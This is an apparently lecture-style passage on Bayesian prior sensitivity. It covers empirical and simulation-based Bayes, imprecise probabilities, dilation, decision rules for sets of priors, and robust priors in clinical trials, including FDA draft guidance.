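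They also object that population empirical Bayes uses the data twice, as does choosing the prior with the highest marginal likelihood. Kucukelbir and Blei admit this. The critics add that the latent dataset is invented, whereas the levels in good hierarchical models correspond to something real, such as drugs and the side effects that patients report. The groups in those models inform one another through that structure.

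Polson and colleagues also argue that the programme confuses robustness with averaging. Robustness in Berger's sense is a property of an inference, whereas averaging over datasets replaces the inference with a different one. The distinction is sound, and the calculation with α = 10 supports it, since the population posterior is as sensitive to the prior after ten million readings as it was at the start. But a new target can still be useful, because with the noisy instrument the ordinary posterior is robust to the prior and yet gives the wrong accuracy.

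Polson and colleagues recommend a full hierarchical model instead, with a prior on whatever empirical Bayes would estimate, such as a Dirichlet process prior on the population distribution. They argue that modern algorithms have made such models practical, so empirical Bayes is no longer worth its statistical drawbacks. This argument is strongest when there are few groups. Suppose each of five groups has one measurement with variance 1, and the groups' true values vary with variance 0.1 around an unknown centre. If the analyst estimates the centre from the data and then treats it as known, a nominal 95% interval for one group's value contains it only 74% of the time. With 1,000 groups, the figure is 94.9%. Polson and colleagues accept that empirical Bayes works well with many groups, and cite a drug-safety model with thousands of drug and side-effect pairs, where empirical and full Bayes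 gave nearly identical answers.

The full model also has drawbacks. Its extra level needs a prior, and the analyst must check how sensitive the posterior is to that prior too. Diaconis and Freedman showed with their location problem that a Dirichlet process is not automatically safe. Polson and colleagues recommend the horseshoe prior for problems where most effects are close to zero, but they acknowledge that simulation with it can be slow in high dimensions. They add that some analysts still estimate its overall scale from the data because a prior for that scale is hard to specify.

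They concede that the population posterior is a well-defined target that minimises the average divergence from the individual posteriors, and that using it for prediction is defensible when the model is wrong. This concession does not cover the optimum of the F-ELBO, which minimises the divergence in the other direction.

### The case for learning the prior from the population

Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025) come closest to a reply with their defence of estimated priors in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*, the work behind the first part of the lecture. They consider many unknowns at once, such as the true values behind a table of noisy measurements. If the order of the unknowns carries no information, de Finetti's theorem implies that they behave like independent draws from a common, unknown distribution g. Similar theorems cover tables whose rows and columns can be reordered, and maps whose statistical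 pattern is the same everywhere. A full Bayesian analysis would average over the posterior for g, but Wu and colleagues use the single g with the highest marginal likelihood.

Wu and colleagues justify using a single estimate of g, instead of averaging over its posterior, by noting that one g generated the whole dataset. With enough data, the posterior should concentrate on that g, and averaging would change little. Polson and colleagues answer that this only moves the double use of the data up a level, and that intervals will be too narrow when the data do not determine g precisely. Wu and colleagues' simulations address this objection only in part, because they measured the accuracy of the estimates and not whether the intervals had the stated coverage. Their method for tables had a lower error than two other empirical Bayes methods in 50 of 60 simulated settings for recovering a table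 from noisy data. Most of the exceptions were tables with only 20 rows, where g is harder to estimate.

The second part of the lecture covers scientific simulators, which can generate data but give no formula for the likelihood. In *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume that each unit, such as a city, has its own θ. They start from any prior, compute each unit's posterior, and use the average of these posteriors, which is a population posterior with α = 1, as the next prior. They prove that if the posteriors are exact and some prior reproduces F, no round moves the data distribution implied by the prior further from F. They also prove that the gap shrinks to zero if, in addition, the relative entropy between the starting prior and a prior that reproduces F is finite.

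For the noisy instrument, suppose that each reading has its own θ and that F is normal. The base prior has mean 0 and variance 2. After one round the mean is 1.0 and the variance 2.44, and after three rounds they are 1.46 and 2.87. They converge to 1.5 and 3, the same mean and variance that predictive variational inference gives. The starting prior loses its influence because each round replaces it, unlike the fixed prior in the population posterior.

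This depends on whether the data can distinguish between priors. If an instrument measures only the sum of two unknowns, neither Bayes' rule nor the method's rounds change how the prior divides that sum between them. The noisy instrument has a similar problem. Its extra spread could come from variation in θ or from larger errors, and the method attributes all of it to θ because Shen and colleagues assume that the simulator is accurate.

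In tests on five simulators with known true values, learning the prior always reduced the error. For a simple normal model, the mean squared error fell from 0.410 to 0.034, almost matching the 0.033 that the true prior gave. For a predator-prey model, it fell only from 0.569 to 0.371, while the true prior gave 0.006. In a survey about digital cameras, the fixed prior predicted people's choices best when there were few earlier choices per person, and the learned prior overtook it after about nine. For measles in 40 British cities between 1944 and 1965, the learned prior gave the most accurate forecasts of average incidence for most record lengths. Both studies of real data compared the learned prior with a fixed prior and with separate fits for each person or city, but not with the full hierarchical model that Polson and colleagues recommend.

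The third part of the lecture combines randomised experiments with observational studies, whose bias is normally unknown. Blei's group proposes using calibration studies, in which the true effect is known to be zero, to learn how large such biases tend to be. Polson and colleagues call this a coherent and elegant application of empirical Bayes, but they want a prior on the mean and variance of the bias, because a handful of calibration studies would leave both uncertain. They also point out that the method assumes the biases in the calibration studies resemble those in the studies of interest. This is plausible when both use the same database and less so otherwise. A full hierarchical model that treats the two sets of studies alike makes the same assumption.

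## What should one believe and do when the priors disagree?

An analyst with one measurement and one unknown has no population from which to learn a prior, and may be left with a range of posterior probabilities. In the running example, allowing 10% contamination of the prior puts the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1 anywhere between 0.40 and 0.61. What the analyst should believe about θ then depends on what the class of priors represents.

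### Two readings of a class of priors

Good and Berger held the candidate reading, in which one prior would express the analyst's beliefs exactly, but the analyst cannot identify it. Each prior in the class is a candidate, and the range measures how much the answer depends on which one is right.

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed the collective reading, in which only the whole set of priors represents the analyst's state of belief. No member has to be the analyst's true prior, because the evidence may not support any single number. Pericchi describes the aim as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". The smallest and largest probabilities that the set gives an event are called the event's lower and upper probabilities.

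The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the collective reading with two coins. One has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. A single prior gives both a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next, although the evidence about them is very different. A set of priors can give the tested coin 1/2 and the untested coin the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of single priors reply that the difference in evidence appears in how much each probability changes with new data. With a uniform prior on the bias, one more head moves the untested coin from 0.50 to 0.67 and the tested coin only from 0.50 to 0.505. But this difference in how the probabilities change does not justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

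Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how the two readings can lead to different judgements of the same bets. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single prior fits both, so on the candidate reading the pattern is a mistake whichever candidate is right. On the collective reading it can be reasonable, because the preferred bets have known chances of 1/3 and 2/3, while the chance of blue could be as low as 0 and that of "red or yellow" as low as 1/3.

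Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on this pattern. Some have found in experiments that it is less common than usually supposed, and others attribute it to people's suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

### Near-ignorance classes

The obvious way to represent complete ignorance is the class of all distributions, which gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Such a class is called vacuous. It can still support firm conclusions, such as Berger and Sellke's lower bound on the probability of a point null, but the lower and upper posterior probabilities usually remain 0 and 1.

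A near-ignorance class is a compromise. It is vacuous about the most important questions before the data arrive, and informative afterwards. For a normal measurement, Pericchi and Walley proposed the double exponential priors with a fixed standard deviation τ and any centre μ:

π(θ) = (1/(√2 τ)) exp(−√2 |θ − μ|/τ), for −∞ < μ < ∞.

In the running example, take τ = √2, so that each prior has variance 2, like the base prior. Before the measurement, the mean of θ could be any number, and the probability that θ is positive could be anywhere between 0 and 1. After a reading of 1.5, the posterior mean lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and the probability that θ is positive lies between 0.69 and 0.99. Because the slope of the log-prior is never steeper than 1, a prior moves the estimate by at most 1 from the reading, however far away it is centred. After n measurements the limit is 1/n.

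The range of the posterior mean is equally wide for every reading, because some prior in the class always agrees with the data. An analyst who uses this class therefore gets no warning of prior-data conflict. The analyst also still has to choose τ, and halving τ doubles the range. Pericchi accepts that such classes need some elicitation.

### Does coherence require a single prior?

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the event occurs. If the person's prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses money whatever happens. Dennis Lindley reached a similar conclusion in 1982 by scoring people on the numbers they use to express uncertainty.

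Both arguments assume that a person has one number for each event. Walley dropped that assumption and allowed a person's highest buying price to be below their lowest selling price. An analyst whose probability for θ > 1 runs from 0.40 to 0.61 would buy the bet for £0.40 or less, sell it for £0.61 or more, and do neither at prices in between. No opponent can make this analyst lose for certain, because every bet they accept has an expected value of at least zero under every prior in the class. The total therefore has an expected value of at least zero too, which would be impossible if it were always negative. In a thesis on imprecise probability, Bradley criticises the betting argument and two others, one based on the accuracy of beliefs and one on representation theorems, which derive probabilities from preferences.

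Representation theorems usually require a person to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objected that being undecided is different from being indifferent. An extra £10 would settle the choice between two jobs for someone who was indifferent, but often not for someone who was undecided. Without this requirement, the theorems yield a set of probabilities, one for each way of completing the person's preferences. The drawback is that an analyst with such a set may decline both sides of a bet, whereas anyone with a single prior finds at least one side acceptable.

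### Does choosing the class need a prior of its own?

Another objection is that an analyst who is unsure of the prior should assign probabilities to the possible priors. But averaging the priors using those probabilities gives a single prior again, and if the analyst is unsure of the probabilities too, the problem repeats.

Choosing a class requires less than this, because the analyst only has to say which priors to include, not how probable each one is. The boundary is still arbitrary, since few people could explain why they allow 10% contamination and not 12%. If the class grows with ε, the analyst can avoid choosing a boundary by finding the ε at which the conclusion fails. In the running example, the base posterior gives probability 0.89 to θ being positive. That probability stays above 0.8 for every contamination up to 12%, and above 0.5 for every contamination up to 49%. The analyst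 then has to judge whether an error that large in the prior is credible, and still has to decide which kinds of contamination to allow.

### Can a vacuous set learn?

Suppose that one of two hypotheses is true, the prior probability of the first is q, and the data have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under them. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is

p₁q / (p₁q + p₂(1 − q)).

If the prior probability q of the first hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the posterior, even if the data are a thousand times more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from a trivial model, and noted that priors close to vacuous can still give reasonable posteriors. For example, if q lies between 0.01 and 0.99, the same data give a posterior between 0.91 and 0.99999. Bradley (2022) argues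 in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

However, even a class of priors that is not vacuous about everything can leave the posterior mean unrestricted, no matter how much data is collected. Suppose an analyst in the running example allows every normal prior with variance 2, whatever its mean μ. After n measurements with average x̄, the posterior mean is (2nx̄ + μ)/(2n + 1), which can still be any number because μ can. The double exponential class also allows any centre, but one measurement restricts its posterior means to a bounded interval. The difference comes from the tails, as it did for the expert's normal and Cauchy priors.

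One proposed remedy is to discard priors that make the observed data extremely improbable. If the analyst keeps only normal priors whose marginal likelihood is at least 15% of the highest in the class, the posterior mean lies between 0.4 and 2.6 after one reading of 1.5, and between 1.49 and 1.51 after 100 readings that average 1.5. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and the method uses the data twice, as the type-II maximum likelihood prior does.

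### Dilation

New evidence can also make a set of probabilities less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a coin with unknown probability b of landing heads, and reveals only whether they matched. Before the report, the fair coin landed heads with probability exactly 1/2. The probability of a match is also 1/2 for every b, since

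½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½.

The coins both land heads with probability b/2, so by Bayes' rule

P(fair coin landed heads | match) = (b/2)/(1/2) = b,

and after a mismatch the probability is 1 − b. If b could be anything from 0 to 1, either report spreads the probability for the fair coin from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied the effect systematically in 1993 and worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to it.

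The philosopher Roger White used a similar puzzle to argue against imprecise probabilities. The analyst knows beforehand that the interval will be 0 to 1 after either report, and White argued that a person should already hold an opinion they are certain to hold later. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note a conflict with the classical result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose a bet wins £11 if the fair coin landed heads and loses £10 otherwise. Before the report, its expected value is £0.50. After either report, its worst expected value is −£10, so an analyst who judges bets by their worst expected value would pay up to £0.50 not to hear the report.

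The main reply to White is that the interval leaves out part of the analyst's belief. For each value of b, the probabilities b and 1 − b average to 1/2, so under every prior in the set, the expected posterior probability of heads on the fair coin equals its prior probability. The two reports give the same interval but different sets of posteriors. After a match, the priors that favour heads on the unknown coin also favour heads on the fair coin, and after a mismatch they favour tails on it. Every posterior after a match also gives the two coins the same probability of heads, which the interval does not show.

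On the candidate reading, dilation is an accurate sensitivity report. Given the match, the analyst knows exactly as much about the fair coin as about b, so if b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability spreads only over that range. The objection about free information is more serious, because it concerns what the analyst does rather than how they describe their beliefs. Dilation also occurs outside coin puzzles, and *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that it persists in some robust Bayesian models as the data accumulate.

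### Rules for acting on a set

An analyst with a single prior chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. With a set of priors, different priors may favour different actions, so the analyst needs another rule. Suppose that in the running example θ above 1 means that a machine is faulty, and that the probability of a fault ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 after rounding. The owner can carry on, shut the machine down, or buy a repair contract at a fixed price. Losses are in thousands of pounds, and the regret of an action under a prior is its expected loss minus that of the best action under the same prior.

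| Action | Loss if θ ≤ 1 | Loss if θ > 1 | Expected loss, probability of fault 0.4 | Expected loss, probability of fault 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| Shut down | 90 | 20 | 62 | 48 | 22 |
| Repair contract | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 15 |

- **Worst-case expected loss.** The owner picks the action whose highest expected loss over the set is smallest. This is the contract, at 55.
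- **Regret.** The owner picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, and carries on.
- **Admissibility under some member.** Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, permits any action that is best under at least one prior in the set. Carrying on is best when the probability of a fault is below 0.53, and shutting down is best above it. The contract is never best, because one of the other two always has an expected loss below 53.
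- **Suspending judgement.** The owner prefers one action to another only if every prior agrees. No pair here meets that condition, so the owner has no preference among the three.

Each rule has a drawback. The worst-case rule judges each action by its most pessimistic prior, and in this table it selects an action that is not optimal under any prior in the set. The regret rule's choice can change when another action becomes available. If the owner could also replace the machine, at a loss of 100 if it was sound and 0 if it was faulty, the largest regret of carrying on would rise to 20, while that of the contract would stay at 15. The owner would then switch to the contract, although the losses from both actions were unchanged. E-admissibility leaves two actions and needs a further rule to choose between them.

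Suspending judgement is reasonable if the owner can wait for more readings. After 100 readings averaging 1.5, the probability of a fault is nearly 1 under every 10% contamination, so every prior favours shutting down. If the owner cannot wait, suspending judgement in practice means keeping the current arrangement. The philosopher Jon Williamson objected that such indecision paralyses decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that representing options as incomparable was one of the reasons for using sets of priors.

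Decisions made in sequence are harder to defend. Adam Elga imagined a coin of unknown bias and two bets, offered one after the other. Bet A loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and bet B wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails, so taking both guarantees £5. Someone who judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, while someone who minimises regret accepts both. Under E-admissibility each refusal is permissible, but no single prior supports refusing both bets, since refusing A requires the probability of heads to be at least 0.6 and refusing B requires it to be at most 0.4.

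Elga concluded that probabilities should be sharp. Chandler disputes this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Elga later acknowledged that some decision rules for sets of probabilities do rule out refusing both bets. Choosing a plan for both bets in advance also solves the problem, since taking both has the best worst case. This also works for the bet on the fair coin, because planning to take it whatever the report has an expected value of £0.50 under every prior. But the person must then keep to the plan even after a report that makes the bet look bad in the worst case.

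### Responses to a wide range

When neither further elicitation nor more data can narrow a wide range, there are several ways to reach an answer.

One option is to choose a heavy-tailed prior such as the Cauchy. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009) recommend this for clinical trials in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*. Analysts of trials usually choose conjugate priors, which have convenient formulas and fairly light tails. In one example, experience with similar drugs suggests a response rate of around 0.2, but 16 of 20 patients respond. A conjugate prior gives an estimate of 0.54, while a Cauchy prior with the same centre and scale on the log-odds gives 0.77, close to the observed 0.80. For the next 40 patients, these estimates predict about 22 and 31 responses.

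Fúquene and colleagues' second example uses two real trials of a rotavirus vaccine. In Finland, 8 of 1,128 vaccinated infants and 92 of 1,145 on placebo had severe gastroenteritis. The effect was much weaker in Venezuela, where 70 of 1,112 vaccinated infants and 135 of 1,095 on placebo had it. They used the Finnish result as the prior for the Venezuelan trial and estimated the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness with the vaccine divided by the odds with placebo.

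| Prior | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, from the Finnish trial | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Cauchy, same centre and scale | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Flat | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.65 |

The normal prior pulled the estimate well towards Finland, although the researchers who ran the trial had concluded that children in the two countries responded differently because their exposure to the virus differed. The Cauchy prior had almost no effect. Fúquene and colleagues prove more generally that the posterior approaches the one from a flat prior as the conflict between prior and data grows, provided the prior's tails fall like a power of the distance and the likelihood's tails fall fast enough. For binomial data, one success and one failure are enough to meet the condition on the likelihood.

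They suggest that applying Bayes' rule then does the sensitivity analysis automatically. But when the data conflict with a heavy-tailed prior, the posterior follows the data and nothing flags the conflict. A referee objected that someone who had built a prior carefully would want it to count, or at least want the conflict investigated. Fúquene and colleagues answer that nobody can tell whether their beliefs follow a normal distribution or one with slightly heavier tails. That is a good reason to include heavy-tailed priors in the class, but a weaker reason to use only them, since with a Cauchy prior the posterior would also have followed the faulty instrument's reading of 10.

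Another option is the full hierarchical model that Polson and colleagues recommend. Fúquene and colleagues warn that it doesn't remove the problem, because light-tailed priors within the hierarchy can still pull an unusual group towards the others without limit.

Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, offer a way to combine the disagreeing analyses. They complain that a sensitivity analysis gives no formal route from several posteriors to a judgement. Model averaging would supply one, but it requires a probability for every model and assumes that one of them is true. They avoid both by asking only for means, variances and covariances. If G is the list of posterior expectations of a quantity y from the different analyses, their assessment is

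E[y] + Cov[y, G] Var[G]⁻¹ (G − E[G]).

They prove that its expected squared distance from y is no greater than that of the original analysis. The same holds for its distance from the judgement the analyst will hold after seeing the data. The proof needs only the weak assumption that an analyst who is sure they will later prefer one option does not prefer the other now.

Suppose the analyst in the running example used a prior variance of 2 for convenience but, when asked, judges the variance of θ to be 3. The base analysis estimates θ as 2x/3. The formula multiplies this by 1.125, so for a reading of 1.5 the estimate rises from 1 to 1.125, which is also what a prior with variance 3 gives. In complex models, the analyst can estimate the covariances by simulating data sets and running every analysis on each one, which can take a lot of computing. Williamson and Goldstein applied the method to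 a computationally demanding model of ocean temperatures. The combined answer still depends on the analyst's means and variances, but these are easier to judge than a full prior.

The analyst can also report only the range. This is the most honest choice when readers hold different priors, but it leaves the decision to them.

### Practice in clinical trials

According to Fúquene and colleagues, trial analysts commonly repeat the calculation with a clinical prior, a sceptical one and a noninformative one. A sceptical prior gives little probability to large benefits, and an enthusiastic prior expects a benefit. A trial has given a strong result if it would persuade someone with the sceptical prior that the treatment works, or someone with the enthusiastic prior that it doesn't. The priors are usually all conjugate, so these comparisons rarely test the effect of heavier tails.

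The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) suggests sceptical priors where several closely related drugs have failed, though it notes that these have not been standard practice. It suggests enthusiastic priors for deciding whether to stop a trial early for lack of benefit. Under the draft, companies should fix and justify the prior before the trial and state how many patients' worth of information it contains. They should also simulate what would happen if the prior and data conflicted, and plan analyses under a range of reasonable alternative priors. The final report should include the results under priors that borrow more or less from earlier studies.

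The FDA describes two ways to borrow less. Static discounting reduces the influence of earlier data by a fixed amount, for example by raising the prior to a power below 1. Raising the Finnish prior to a power of 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.42, and a power of 0.1 gives 0.47. Dynamic discounting borrows less when the new data conflict with the old. For example, a prior can give equal weight to the Finnish result and to a wide normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on the log-odds scale. The Venezuelan data then reduce the weight on the Finnish part from 1/2 to about 1 in 3,000, and the odds ratio is 0.48. Reporting all these results would show readers how much of the estimate came from Finland.

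According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the drug industry's trade group PhRMA objected that the draft could discourage noninformative priors by asking for as much documentation for them as for informative ones. The guidance notes that a noninformative prior can have a large effect when the data contain little information about a parameter, so such priors need some checking too.

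Sensitivity analysis seems to be uncommon outside regulated trials, though this is an impression reported by Kallioinen and colleagues, not a count. Software may make it more common. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents an R package that takes an analyst from expert opinions to a report on the prior. In its invented example, a cancer drug has to beat a response rate of 30%. Two experts expect rates of 30% and 42%, and their averaged prior has a mean of 36%. At an interim check, 18 of 40 patients have responded.

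Over a grid of alternative priors, the posterior mean ranges from 0.33 to 0.52, and the probability that the rate exceeds 30% ranges from 0.71 to 1. Penn concludes that the result never reverses, because the posterior mean stays above 30% throughout the grid. But a trial usually succeeds when the probability that the rate exceeds 30% passes a threshold set in advance, so the conclusion depends on the threshold. If it is 0.95, the trial succeeds under the averaged prior, which gives about 0.97, but fails under a prior that gives 0.71, the lowest value in the grid. It also fails under the first expert's prior, which gives about 0.93, and succeeds under the second's, which gives 0.99.
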